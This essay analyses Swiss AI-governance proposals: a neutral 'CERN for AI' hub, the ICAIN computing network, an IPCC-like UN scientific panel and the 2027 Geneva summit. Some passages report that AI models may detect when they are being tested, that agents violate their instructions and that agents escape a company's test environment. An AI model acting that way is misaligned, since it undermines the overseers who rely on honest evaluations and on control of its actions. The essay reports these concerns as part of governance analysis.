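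The proposal relies on science diplomacy, the use of scientific cooperation to improve relations between states. Researchers from rival countries share methods and standards of evidence, so they can work together while their governments disagree, and the personal contacts they make may help later. AI seemed well suited to this in 2019 because AI researchers published much of their work freely and criticised governments that tried to restrict exchange. A joint laboratory would show that AI need not be a zero-sum game, in which one side can gain only what the other loses.

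Most of these premises are plausible, but the conclusion also assumes that governments will compete less because their scientists cooperate. The paper supports this assumption mainly with the examples of the International Space Station and CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva.

### Other CSS work on the AI race

The CSS had already studied the AI race in 2018, when Fischer wrote about China's AI ambitions in CSS Analysis no. 220. Merz's *Europa im globalen KI-Wettlauf* (CSS Analysis no. 247) came out in June 2019, three months after the hub paper, so it cannot have been a basis for the proposal, but it gives figures that the hub paper lacks. The United States had almost 40% of the venture capital for AI and nearly half of the start-ups. China planned to catch up by 2020, overtake the United States by 2025 and lead the world by 2030. Europe was ahead only in research, with 28%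 of the academic papers on AI in 2017, against 25% for China and 17% for the United States.

These figures confirm that good research and commercial power no longer went together. They also point to a problem for the hub, since another research laboratory would strengthen Europe in the one area where it was already strong. Merz thinks Europe could specialise in well-regulated, ethically grounded AI, a niche he believes the Americans and Chinese neglect. His advice is about how to compete, the perspective that Fischer and Wenger considered too narrow.

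### What the hub would do

The hub would have four functions. It would bring leading researchers together for basic research, including work on alternatives to deep learning, the method behind most recent progress. It would study the technical and social risks of AI, with help from the humanities and social sciences. Its researchers would advise the bodies that develop norms for AI, and it would train master's and doctoral students. Branches in other parts of the world could develop applications with local partners.

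All states could join the hub. Fischer and Wenger expected a "coalition of the willing" to start it and wanted the founding members to come from several regions so that nobody would mistake it for one region's attempt to get ahead. Members would pay according to their wealth and could contribute in kind, for example with equipment or staff. The hub could have the same relationship with the UN as the International Atomic Energy Agency, which is autonomous but reports to the General Assembly and the Security Council.

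The paper is unclear about who would receive the results. It praises open publication but promises the results to member states "as a collective good". Sharing them only with members would give a rival outside the hub reason to fear it, while sharing them with everyone would give governments less reason to join and pay. CERN handles this problem by publishing its results and giving members other benefits, such as votes, jobs and contracts for their companies.

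### How far the comparison with CERN holds

Twelve European states founded CERN in 1954, less than ten years after many of them had fought one another. None belonged to the Soviet bloc, and the United States has never been a full member. Formal cooperation with Soviet physicists began only in the 1960s. CERN's history therefore supports starting with a coalition of the willing, but offers little evidence that the main rivals of an era will found a laboratory together.

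The space station is no better a precedent. Russia joined the project after the Cold War, when political relations had already improved, and China has never taken part.

Switzerland's neutrality also does not determine whom CERN works with, because the member states decide that. After Russia invaded Ukraine, they decided to end the laboratory's cooperation with Russia, and the agreement expired in 2024. An AI hub would need its own rule on what happens when one member attacks another.

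The economics also differ. No company wanted to build a giant particle accelerator, and few European states could have afforded one alone, so physicists had to go where governments had pooled their money. In AI, companies own the largest machines, and a hub would have to compete with them for researchers. Since 2019 that competition has moved to Switzerland, which Fischer and Wenger hoped could become an alternative to Silicon Valley. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded their research in Zurich, according to Swissinfo's *In AI arms race, Swiss neutrality is double-edged sword*. In 2025 Switzerland had more than 110 AI researchers and inventors per 100,000 inhabitants, the highest figure in the world. A public hub would find plenty of talent nearby but would have to match these companies' salaries.

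### Civilian research and military use

Fischer and Wenger call AI a dual-use technology, one with both civilian and military uses, but they want the hub to serve only peaceful ones. They point out that Switzerland made a special effort to keep military research out of CERN. An AI hub could likewise refuse money from armed forces and reject weapons projects.

The hub could not control what others did with its results. The discovery of the Higgs boson has had no military use, but a better way to recognise small objects in blurred images would help drone operators as much as radiologists. Limiting the hub to basic research would not reliably prevent military use, because theory can be put into practice quickly. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. By 2026 the US military was reportedly using such a model to propose targets in Iran.

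The hub could therefore promise not to work for armies, but it could not guarantee that its research would never be used in weapons. Publishing everything would at least treat all states alike, which matters for neutrality policy. Sharing results only with members would be harder to defend if the United States had joined and China had not.

### Whether open research slows a race

A hypothetical example shows how open research could affect a race. The leading country needs 24 more months to build a powerful AI system, and its rival needs 30. The leader can spend up to six months on safety tests and still not finish behind its rival. The hub could change this in three ways:

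- It publishes a method that saves both countries six months. The lead stays the same, but the system arrives sooner and everyone else has less time to prepare.
- It publishes a method that the leader had already discovered in secret. Only the rival saves six months, so both need 24, and the leader can no longer test without falling behind.
- It finds a way to complete six months of safety tests in two. The leader can now test thoroughly and keep four months of its lead.

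The hub's effect depends on what it studies. Research that makes AI more capable probably intensifies the AI race, while research that makes testing cheaper helps even if the race continues. The hub's second function, the study of risks, is therefore a better argument for building it than the first. However, the two kinds of research can't always be separated. Techniques for making language models follow instructions, for example, also made them much easier to sell.

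States have no reason to race for discoveries that the hub will share with everyone, as Fischer and Wenger could reply, but they do have reason to race for those that companies keep to themselves. Leading developers have become more secretive since the paper appeared. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it did not disclose the model's size or training method.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank that has designed a European "CERN for AI", is more cautious about openness. Its *CERN for AI* recommends transparency "where responsible" and several levels of security. This approach is more realistic for a laboratory that builds powerful models, but it would weaken the claim to serve all countries equally.

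### Whether the great powers would join

American experts have also proposed a shared laboratory, but for allies. A white paper from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, describes a Multilateral AI Research Institute in which "like-minded countries" would pool their resources and promote democratic values. The institute would also reinforce American leadership in research and in setting norms, and China could hardly join on those terms. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US president and Congress, had recommended such an institute in March 2021.

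The European Union has similar ambitions. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced investments of €200 billion and said she wanted to repeat CERN's success. Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’* warns that Switzerland's role may be limited because it is outside the EU. Fischer and Wenger, however, had listed non-membership among Switzerland's advantages as a host for a neutral hub, since it would help the hub reach beyond Europe.

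The hub would also have little to offer the United States and China. Its main material benefit is shared computing infrastructure that no member could build alone. This would attract Kenya or Switzerland, but American and Chinese companies already have such infrastructure. Washington and Beijing might send experts to study how AI systems fail, since both would benefit from fewer accidents and neither would have to reveal its best models. A full hub is more plausible as an association of small and medium-sized powers, which would make its members less dependent but would not reduce the rivalry between the United States and China.

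### Who would pay

Fischer and Wenger propose a rule for sharing the costs but no budget. The think tank CFG estimates that its proposed European laboratory would cost €35 billion over three years, mostly to secure competitive computing power. CFG's *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* estimates that the laboratory would need some 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips to compete with the leading companies by 2026. Alps, the Swiss national supercomputer, has about 10,000 superchips of an older type.

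CFG's budget is about €11.7 billion a year. If Switzerland paid 4%, roughly its share of CERN's budget, it would owe about €470 million a year, around a third of what the federal government gave ETH Zurich in 2022. According to Digital Watch's *Welcome address*, the Federal Council has approved CHF 269 million to strengthen International Geneva as a whole. CFG's full budget of €35 billion is about 130 times that amount.

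The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Swiss proposal, because CFG wants Europe to build its own frontier models and become more competitive, whereas the CSS paper is about basic research. A laboratory with 500 researchers, at an assumed CHF 300,000 each for salary and support, would cost CHF 150 million a year before computing. A group of rich states could easily afford that. But the paper also calls for a "globally competitive" hub that attracts the world's best AI researchers, many of whom want to work with the largest models. The hub would have to pay for such models or rely on companies for access.

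Some scientists oppose a central laboratory regardless of its cost. When the European Commission considered one in 2020, researchers doubted that a single organisation could tackle all the challenges, according to Times Higher Education's *Scientists split as Europe paves way for ‘Cern of AI’* (2020). Private donors could pay for part of a hub. Bloomberg's *Ex-Google CEO Funds AI Research at Europe’s Top Physics Hub CERN* reports a $48 million gift from a fund of Eric and Wendy Schmidt for algorithms that analyse data from CERN's collider. That is generous for a research programme but would cover about a day and a half of CFG's budget. A laboratory that depended on American technology fortunes would also have trouble convincing Beijing of its neutrality.

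### The International Computation and AI Network

In January 2024 the Swiss foreign ministry and its partners launched a more modest project, the International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN), at the World Economic Forum in Davos. ICAIN gives researchers, especially in poorer countries, access to supercomputers and expertise. The other founders are ETH Zurich, its sister university EPFL in Lausanne, the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), the European research network ELLIS, the Finnish computing centre CSC and Data Science Africa, which trains African data scientists.

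ETH Zurich (2024) named two supercomputers for the network, Alps in Switzerland and LUMI in Finland. Researchers apply with their own projects and use only resources they could not otherwise obtain. ICAIN makes the results public and requires openness about models and training data.

Manouan, Anagbah and colleagues (2026) describe four obstacles to AI development in Africa: scarce high-performance computing, cloud services that do not fit local payment systems, volatile exchange rates, and strict data laws that hinder cooperation between countries. A free allocation on Alps addresses the first three but not the data laws, which may become a bigger problem if a project has to send sensitive data to Switzerland.

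The most advanced of ICAIN's five pilot projects tests weather forecasts for Africa, where accuracy matters because 95% of farming in the sub-Saharan region depends on rain. Ciira wa Maina, a professor in Kenya, and his team ran Google DeepMind's forecasting model GraphCast on the Alps supercomputer and compared its forecasts with measurements from more than 100 African weather stations. According to Russo (2026), the errors for rainfall and temperature were about twice as large as is typical for Europe. Maina attributes this to training data that miss local weather patterns, and hopes to retrain the model with regional data next. The project has not yet reduced the errors, but measuring them is useful because a farmer who trusted such a forecast might plant at the wrong time.

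In another pilot, ETH Zurich and EPFL are working with the ICRC on language models for humanitarian work, where data about conflicts are sensitive. The third uses AI to detect plant diseases early. The other two are educational. One teaches AI skills in East African farming communities, and the other is an open-source game called "The AI Driving License".

ICAIN has grown more slowly than its founders planned. They wanted to secure financing during 2024 and have all organisational structures in place by 2025, but in October 2024 ICAIN was still setting up its framework and looking for partners, according to Innovation Park Zurich's *International Computational and AI Network Meeting* (2024). By February 2026 it had an executive director, Katharina Frey, who had worked on the launch at the foreign ministry, but Russo still described all five projects as pilots. An Italian-backed scheme that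 the G7 supports has reached more users, giving 130 African start-ups access to computing resources, including the Leonardo supercomputer, in about a year, according to UNDP's *Africa's AI Builders Go Global*. However, that scheme supports companies, while ICAIN mainly supports research and education.

### A resemblance to the 2019 proposal

ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) notes that ICAIN is nicknamed "CERN for AI", which suggests a link with the CSS paper. The founders' own accounts do not document one. Fischer and Wenger do not appear in ETH Zurich's launch announcement, FDFA's *Swiss Confederation at the heart of an initiative for global access* (2024) or CSC's *The International Computation and AI Network*.

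The paper quite possibly had an informal influence on ICAIN, whose designers may well have read it, given the centre's ties to ETH Zurich and the foreign ministry. But the paper acknowledged that others had already suggested an international research platform, at the AI for Good Summit and in discussions at the OECD, so both projects may simply have drawn on the same debate. foraus' *Making Sense of AI* (October 2019) also proposed strengthening Geneva as a neutral centre, but through a UN body that would assess research instead of conducting it.

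The two projects also differ in purpose:

| | Hub proposed in 2019 | ICAIN |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Less rivalry and safer, more inclusive AI | Wider access to computing and expertise |
| Form | An international laboratory, possibly with branches | A network of existing institutions |
| Members | In principle all states | A ministry, universities, computing centres and research networks |
| Research | Basic research, including on risks | Mostly applications for development and humanitarian work |
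| Link to the UN | Regular reports to the General Assembly and Security Council | Support for the UN's development goals |

ICAIN covers the parts of the proposal that were easiest to carry out, training and applications with local partners, and responds to the paper's concern about inequality. Alexandre Fasel, state secretary at the foreign ministry, argued that the digital divide would widen without it. He said little about rivalry between the great powers in making the case for the network. Better rain forecasts for Kenya are useful, but they don't give the American and Chinese governments a reason to trust each other, and no American or Chinese institution is among the network's founders.

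ICAIN's narrower aim also made it possible, since it required no treaty, new laboratory or consent from a great power. Swiss diplomacy has continued in this direction ahead of the Geneva AI summit in June 2027. The government has chosen Fabiola Gianotti, who led CERN until 2025, as its delegate for the summit, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit*. Indian and Swiss participants discussed trustworthy AI and wider access to computing at a preparatory meeting in Bengaluru, as Free Press Journal's *India & Switzerland Eye Stronger AI Ties* reports.

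## The proposal for a United Nations scientific panel on AI

In October 2019, the foraus paper *Making Sense of Artificial Intelligence* (Kohler, Oberholzer and Zahn, 2019) called for Switzerland to back an AI counterpart of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science for governments. The panel would review research but not conduct any, unlike the neutral AI research laboratory that Fischer and Wenger had proposed seven months earlier. The UN General Assembly established a scientific panel on AI in August 2025. It differs from the foraus proposal most in who chooses the scientists and how they settle disagreements.

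The ideas for the laboratory and the panel came from overlapping groups of people. Kohler had worked at the CSS, and Fischer commented on the foraus paper while it was being written. The paper grew out of "Towards an AI Strategy for Switzerland", a 2019 challenge on foraus's Policy Kitchen. Swissnex San Francisco, part of the Swiss government's science network, helped organise the challenge.

France and Canada had already proposed an "IPCC for AI", the International Panel on AI, in December 2018, and six of the seven G7 digital ministers endorsed it the following May. The plan to launch it at the G7 summit in Biarritz failed, possibly because the United States opposed it. Emmanuel Macron then announced a Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) that would work closely with the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. The foraus paper proposed bringing this partnership into the UN or, if that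 proved impossible, starting a new panel there.

### Four gaps in the governance of AI

Kohler and colleagues began with operationalisation, the work of turning ethical principles into rules that someone can check. Companies and governments had published many principles, but most listed good intentions and drew no red lines. They cited an experiment with 168 students and software developers in which a professional code of ethics had no observable effect on decisions. Since then, the EU has passed its AI Act and the Council of Europe has adopted a convention on AI, so the problem is now less about writing rules than finding out whether they work. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), governments and others already use dozens of governance instruments but rarely measure their effects.

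The next gap was monitoring and forecasting. In 2019 no institution continuously tracked even how much computing power the world had and where it was. The paper cited weather forecasting as an encouraging sign that people can get better at predicting very complex processes. But meteorologists can check thousands of forecasts a year against the next day's weather, and nobody can practise this way on the arrival of an AI that outperforms humans. Data on computing power have improved more than forecasts have. The UN panel can cite the American and Chinese shares of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, although the estimate leaves out secret clusters.

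Kohler and colleagues also thought a global community was lacking. They wanted forums for all countries and direct links between Western and Chinese researchers that could survive political tension. This gap is still wide, since the UN panel reports that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance.

Finally, they saw no shared long-term vision. They thought governments should consider what they wanted from highly capable machines before anyone built them, rather than stumbling forward step by step as countries had with the internet. A scientific panel can say what is likely, but it is poorly suited to providing such a vision because it has no special authority on what is desirable.

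### How far AI resembles climate change

The case for copying the IPCC depends on how similar AI is to climate change. Both problems are complex and uncertain, and one country's decisions affect people in other countries and future generations. Both also need cooperation, since a country with strict rules may lose business to one with lax rules. According to the proposal, cooperation is especially important because of extreme tail risks, meaning unlikely outcomes that would do enormous damage.

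Suppose a technology has a 95% chance of causing 10 units of damage and a 5% chance of causing 1,000. The expected damage is 59.5 units (0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 1,000), of which 50 come from the unlikely outcome. A panel that described only the likely outcome would leave out more than four fifths of the expected damage.

The paper also lists differences between AI and climate change. AI offers much greater benefits than a warmer climate does, and it has direct military uses, so arms races and malicious use matter more. People also disagree about where AI should lead, whereas almost everyone prefers little or no warming. Even if two people accept the same forecast, one may see a world in which machines do all the work as a liberation and the other may see it as a disaster.

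The proposal addresses this disagreement with a scheme from the International Risk Governance Council, which recommends involving more people as a risk becomes harder to judge. Experts can handle complex problems such as deepfakes largely among themselves. Timelines for AI capabilities are uncertain, because nobody can attach reliable probabilities to them. Long-term futures are ambiguous, because people disagree about which ones are good. The proposal calls for a broad public dialogue on these futures, with a secretariat that collects and maps the ideas.

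The comparison leaves out another difference, which weakens the analogy more. Climate scientists can measure the atmosphere themselves and publish the results, but much of the evidence about frontier AI belongs to the companies that build it. The UN panel warns that these companies largely design their own safety tests, and that models may detect when someone is testing them. A body that only reviews published research therefore learns less about AI than the IPCC does about the climate.

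One of the paper's figures also shows how hard forecasting is. The paper repeats an estimate that computer hardware could use 20% to 50% of the world's energy by 2030. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024 and expected that share to reach roughly 3% by 2030. The agency's figures exclude phones and home computers, which would not come close to making up the difference.

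### The design that foraus proposed

Every state could join the panel. Poorer members would receive travel grants and training, which took up about half of the IPCC's early budget. According to the proposal, a treaty is easier to negotiate among a few decisive states, but excluded states may evade rules they had no part in writing. Brazil, India and China stayed out of the Budapest Convention on cybercrime partly because they had not helped write it, though Brazil has since joined.

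Governments would nominate the scientists. Companies and civil society groups could observe and submit material but would have no vote on the final reports. Like the IPCC, the panel would have three main working groups: one to monitor and forecast AI capabilities, one to study effects on society and one to review how well policies work. Member states would report regularly on developments at home.

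The panel would do no original research, because the authors feared that a body with so many members would be too slow and too political to do it. They suggested that the UN explore setting up a separate, leaner research organisation, which could also run a helpdesk for governments without their own experts. Such an organisation might have reduced the dependence on companies' data, if the companies had given it access to their models.

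The IPCC takes five to seven years to produce each assessment. Kohler and colleagues wanted the AI panel to take less than five, with special reports on unexpected developments. They also wanted a working group to identify warning signals of transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society about as profoundly as the industrial revolution did.

The paper names no such signals. A useful signal would have to be measurable and appear early enough for governments to react. One example is the share of an AI company's research that its own models carry out. The group would also need to set a threshold in advance, since governments and companies will have reasons to explain a signal away once it appears.

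### Why the authors rejected consensus

Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line and by consensus. Kohler and colleagues advised against this for AI because a few relatively unimportant parties could block findings they disliked. Scientists almost never agree unanimously, so a panel that needed everyone's consent might publish only findings that nobody objected to. Kohler and colleagues also cited research on the IPCC to argue that consensus had drawn attention away from weak signals of environmental catastrophe and led to the overall risk being played down.

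A calculation supports the first part of the argument. If 190 governments vote on a finding and each has an independent 1% chance of objecting, they will all agree only about 15% of the time (0.99^190). Under a two-thirds rule, 64 governments would have to object to block the finding, which would practically never happen. In practice, governments tend to object to findings that threaten their interests rather than at random, so a consensus rule is most likely to remove the findings that have consequences.

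The paper favoured one vote per country and a qualified majority, arguing that a simple majority might weaken the reports' authority and make large powers hesitate to join. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) later proposed a similar rule for the UN panel, under which an advisory council would aim for consensus but could approve a report with two thirds of the votes.

Qualified majorities also have a weakness, because they can exclude a minority's warning. Suppose 30 of 40 experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 1% and the other ten put it at 20%. Under consensus, they may agree only that the risk is above zero. Under a two-thirds majority, the 30 can publish "about 1%" and leave out the higher estimate. Reporting both groups' estimates and reasons would give a government more information than either procedure. Kohler and colleagues suggest showing scientific debates in the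 reports, which would protect warnings about extreme risk better than their voting rule.

Great powers might also dislike a qualified majority, since the United States and China would together have only two of about 190 votes. When the General Assembly appointed the UN panel's members in February 2026, the United States requested a vote and strongly objected to the panel, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to two, with only the United States and Paraguay against. A consensus rule would have let the United States block the appointments. Majority voting allowed them to go ahead, but without the support of the country that has most of the large AI clusters.

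### The panel that the UN created

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets out most of the UN panel's design. The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting where the panel presents its report.

| | foraus proposal | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Reduce uncertainty about the speed, causes and effects of progress in AI | Review existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts without prescribing policy |
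| Selection | Governments nominate scientists | Open call; the Secretary-General recommends candidates and the General Assembly appoints them |
| Membership | Open to all states | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity for three years, at most two of the same nationality or affiliation |
| Working groups | Three main groups and one on warning signals | As needed |
| Decisions | One vote per country, qualified majority | No rule in the resolution; "broad consensus" in the first report |
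| Reports | Cycles of under five years, plus special reports | One a year, plus thematic briefs |
| First report | No date proposed | Preliminary report, July 2026 |
| Military scope | No exclusion | Non-military AI only |

On how to select the panel's experts, foraus was closer to the developing countries than to the rich ones. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that developing countries wanted governments to have more say in nominating experts and some guidance over the panel, while the global North fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. Because of his role, Oweke knows the negotiations well but was not a neutral observer. Governments are more likely to accept a report by scientists they nominated, but they may nominate scientists who will not embarrass them.

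More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries answered the open call, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The 40 members include two Americans, two Chinese and a Russian. None is listed as Swiss, although Mennatallah El-Assady, listed under Egypt, is a professor at ETH Zurich. Members who are independent of governments can still have ties to companies, and Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology firms.

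The annual schedule suits AI better than the foraus timetable. The panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. If that continued for five years, the length would grow at least 380-fold (2^(60/7)), and the first chapters of a report would be out of date before the last were finished. Over one year it would grow three- to eightfold, which is a lot but manageable. As Oweke points out, though, the IPCC's long cycles allow extensive review, and a faster schedule leaves less time for it.

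The UN describes its panel as an early-warning system, but the resolution does not provide for a group like the one foraus wanted. The panel can publish a thematic brief at any time and update the General Assembly up to twice a year. It could set up a working group on warning signals without anyone's permission.

The exclusion of military AI from the UN panel's mandate is the biggest loss for security policy. In 2019 Kohler and colleagues listed strategic stability and inadvertent escalation among the issues that AI raises. The panel may study agents that escape from a company's test environment, but not the same agents when an air force uses them to defend its network. Most of what the GCSP has written about nuclear command and autonomous weapons therefore lies outside the panel's mandate. This limit probably made it easier for states to adopt the resolution without a vote in 2025, since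 few of them want UN scientists to assess their weapons.

### The first report and its critics

The panel met for the first time on 3 March 2026 and presented its preliminary report in Geneva four months later. In the executive summary, the members warn plainly that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". They write that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that evidence is accumulating that agents violate their instructions. The break-in at Hugging Face began within a week of the presentation.

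The report therefore counts against the prediction that consensus leads scientists to downplay catastrophe. The test is limited because the members only had to agree broadly and no government had to approve the text. "May lead" is also weak enough that a member who thinks the chance is 1% and one who thinks it is 30% could both sign it.

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, make nearly the opposite complaint to foraus. They ask why the report gives more space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk than to the harms of existing systems, and note that this emphasis matches the research of some prominent panel members. They object that the panel has not explained how it chose its topics, what counts as consensus or how it deals with dissent, though they do not doubt these members' integrity. Virginia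 Dignum has an interest in the matter because she sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

The foraus paper raised the concern that consensus would hide warnings, while Tucker and colleagues fear that it hides doubts about those warnings. The panel could help with both problems by publishing the range of its members' estimates and the strength of the evidence for each. This would also make its warnings more useful to a defence ministry, which has to weigh them against other dangers.

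Tucker and colleagues also criticise the panel for relying on evidence from AI developers after it warned that developers test themselves. The criticism is fair, but the panel has few alternatives while it does no research of its own. The critics list its donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. Switzerland is not among them, though foraus had sought its support for such a panel.

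### A forecast from 2016

Kohler and colleagues wrote that leading AI scientists saw a 50% chance of AI outperforming humans across all tasks within 40 to 45 years, which from 2019 means between 2059 and 2064. The figure comes from a 2016 survey of 352 researchers by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and several colleagues. The respondents' combined answer was 45 years, or about 2061.

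AI Impacts put the question to 2,778 researchers in 2023, and the combined forecast moved earlier, to 2047. The remaining time fell from 45 years in the original forecast to 24, whereas it would have fallen only to 38 if the forecast had not changed.

The survey's definition is narrower than the foraus summary suggests. Respondents were asked when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They were to ignore tasks in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider only whether automation is feasible. A machine that could replace every accountant would therefore meet the definition for accounting even if no firm had bought it.

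Small changes in wording also make a large difference to the forecasts. When AI Impacts asked about the full automation of all occupations, the 50% date in the 2023 survey was 2116, almost 70 years later than for all tasks. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The gap suggests that many respondents had no firm view, and that nobody should base a policy on a particular year. The figure that the proposal took from the best available survey moved by 14 years in the next seven, which also supports its argument for better forecasting.

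### Later work at foraus and the case for Geneva

In December 2023 foraus published a second paper on the subject, by Salomé Eggler and Niniane Paeffgen. *Globale KI-Gouvernanz* (2023), the foraus press release, describes a confusing patchwork of initiatives, including the EU's AI Act and the British safety summit at Bletchley Park, and says that most approaches rely too much on states. Eggler and Paeffgen identify six fields in which Switzerland could still have an influence, and warn that the opportunity is quickly disappearing.

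Their most distinctive idea is a citizens' assembly, in which ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, hear experts and deliberate before making recommendations. It would give civil society and users a voice alongside technology companies. The idea suits the ambiguous questions of 2019, because scientific evidence cannot settle which long-term future is preferable. But a Swiss assembly could represent only Switzerland, whose population is so small that a random sample of 100 people from around the world would include a Swiss resident only about one time in nine.

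Both foraus papers also promote Geneva as a seat of AI governance. The 2019 paper argues that no other city has as many UN institutions relevant to AI, that even small states have missions there, and that Swiss neutrality helps when great powers compete. It acknowledges that Geneva is expensive and that other regions may consider it unfair to put another institution there. It also names Dubai, Singapore and Montreal as competitors.

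Promoting Geneva can conflict with involving many stakeholders. The city's main advantage is its concentration of diplomats, which helps governments far more than a small digital rights group from Nairobi that has to pay for flights and hotels. Online consultations or meetings in changing cities might serve such groups better, but they would not bring a secretariat to Geneva. A Swiss government that wants both may be tempted to favour meetings in Geneva. It could reduce the conflict by paying for travel, as the UN resolution encourages donors to do, and by supporting good proposals for other cities.

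The Swiss government wants broad participation. At the first Global Dialogue in July 2026, the minister Albert Rösti called for a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026).

### What became of the six recommendations

The 2019 paper ended with six recommendations to Switzerland. The government has carried out one of them more or less as proposed, three in part and two not at all.

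The proposal that succeeded was for a tech ambassador, who would serve as a link to large technology firms and promote Swiss values. The foreign ministry set up a digitalisation division under an ambassador, Benedikt Wechsler, whose work included contact with these firms.

The paper also called for a federal AI strategy that included foreign policy. The government adopted a digital foreign policy strategy in 2020 and decided in 2025 how it would regulate AI, but it has not combined the two in one AI strategy. A national action plan is in preparation. The umbrella organisation digitalswitzerland coordinates this work among public, scientific and business actors, according to its *Switzerland to Host the Global AI Summit 2027 in Geneva*. The team preparing the summit is a partial equivalent of the proposed task force for bringing AI institutions to Geneva, because it brings several ministries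 together, but only for a single event.

Switzerland was not among the 15 founding members of the Global Partnership on AI in 2020 and joined only in 2024, when the partnership merged with the OECD's work on AI. The recommendation to host the secretariat in Geneva had failed long before then, because the OECD runs it from Paris. The proposed UN research centre and helpdesk for AI in Geneva has not been set up either. ICAIN, the Swiss-backed computing network, offers researchers some of the expertise that the centre and helpdesk was meant to provide, but it is not a UN body and does not advise governments.

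Geneva has nevertheless become one of the main places where governments discuss AI. The Global Dialogue alternates between Geneva and New York, and the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency in Geneva, contributes staff to the panel's secretariat. The UN office that coordinates the secretariat is in New York, where the panel also held its first meeting. There is no evidence that the foraus paper influenced the UN's decision. The advisory body that recommended the panel could draw on the Franco-Canadian plan and on the IPCC itself.

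### The Geneva summit in June 2027

Switzerland will host the next world AI summit on 21 and 22 June 2027 at the Palexpo exhibition centre. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists it as the fifth in the series, after those in Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. A programme of preparatory events called "Road to Geneva" is open to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society. The summit takes place back to back with AI for Good, the International Telecommunication Union's annual conference on useful applications of AI.

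The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the summit's theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The government has two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity for all, and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. Safe use could include catastrophic risk, but the announcement does not mention loss of control. The organisers want to leave room for new developments, so they could still add the subject after the incidents of summer 2026.

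NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* reports that Rösti said Switzerland wants to establish stable and effective processes for international dialogue and called Geneva "the natural home for this work". This is a sensible ambition, since the summits have changed host and emphasis each time. His ministry, which covers the environment, energy and communications, leads the preparations with the foreign and economic ministries.

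The government estimates that the main event will cost about CHF 6 million, roughly 2% of what it has approved to strengthen International Geneva. In September 2026 Rösti was convinced that the summit would succeed despite its rather small budget, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026). Outside contributions will supplement public money, and the Federal Council promises that sponsors will not influence the agenda or the political results. That promise will be easier to believe if the Council publishes how much each sponsor gives. AI companies are obvious potential sponsors, and they have the most to gain if the summit does little to address binding limits.

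The UN panel's next annual report is due at the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to Mila, the Quebec institute founded by the panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio. The summit follows a few weeks later, and states may decide whether the panel and the Dialogue should continue at the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027. Switzerland could therefore invite the co-chairs to present their findings in Geneva and use the summit to win support for extending the panel's mandate, at almost no extra cost.

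A process tied only to the summits would be less secure, because the next host may have other priorities. Swissinfo reports that the United Arab Emirates will host the next summit in 2028.

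## Dependence on American and Chinese AI

The Swiss government promotes Geneva as neutral ground for AI talks but depends heavily on technology from the United States and China. Before the neutrality vote of September 2026, people were debating whether such a country could still be neutral. They often confuse three questions: what the law of neutrality requires of a state, whether other governments believe the state is neutral, and whether it relies on technology that a foreign government or company could withdraw.

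In a policy brief on the debate after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, foraus (2022) treated economic and moral neutrality as matters of policy rather than law. Technological dependence is a different problem, because allied countries have it too. Germany belongs to NATO and relies on American cloud services much as Switzerland does.

| Case | Law of neutrality | Credibility | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
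| A state at war uses a data centre on Swiss soil | Switzerland must take feasible steps against hostile use | Suffers badly if Switzerland tolerates it | Minor, unless a foreign company runs the centre |
| A Swiss firm sells dual-use AI abroad | If Switzerland restricts private exports of war goods, it must treat both sides equally | Suffers if only one side can buy | The firm depends on foreign customers |
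| A Swiss ministry runs on an American model | No breach in itself | At risk if the model handles secrets from mediation | Heavy |

### A state at war in a Swiss data centre

*Switzerland's position paper on the application of international law in cyberspace* (FDFA, 2021) states that the duties of neutral states also apply to computer networks. If the United States and China were at war and American forces rented computing power near Zurich, Switzerland would have to prevent both sides from using its territory and keep them out of its own military networks. Neither side would be allowed to launch cyber operations from installations on Swiss soil. Marco Roscini, a professor of international law at the University of Westminster, told Swissinfo that clouds and data centres "still have a physical location", so the old rules can apply to them.

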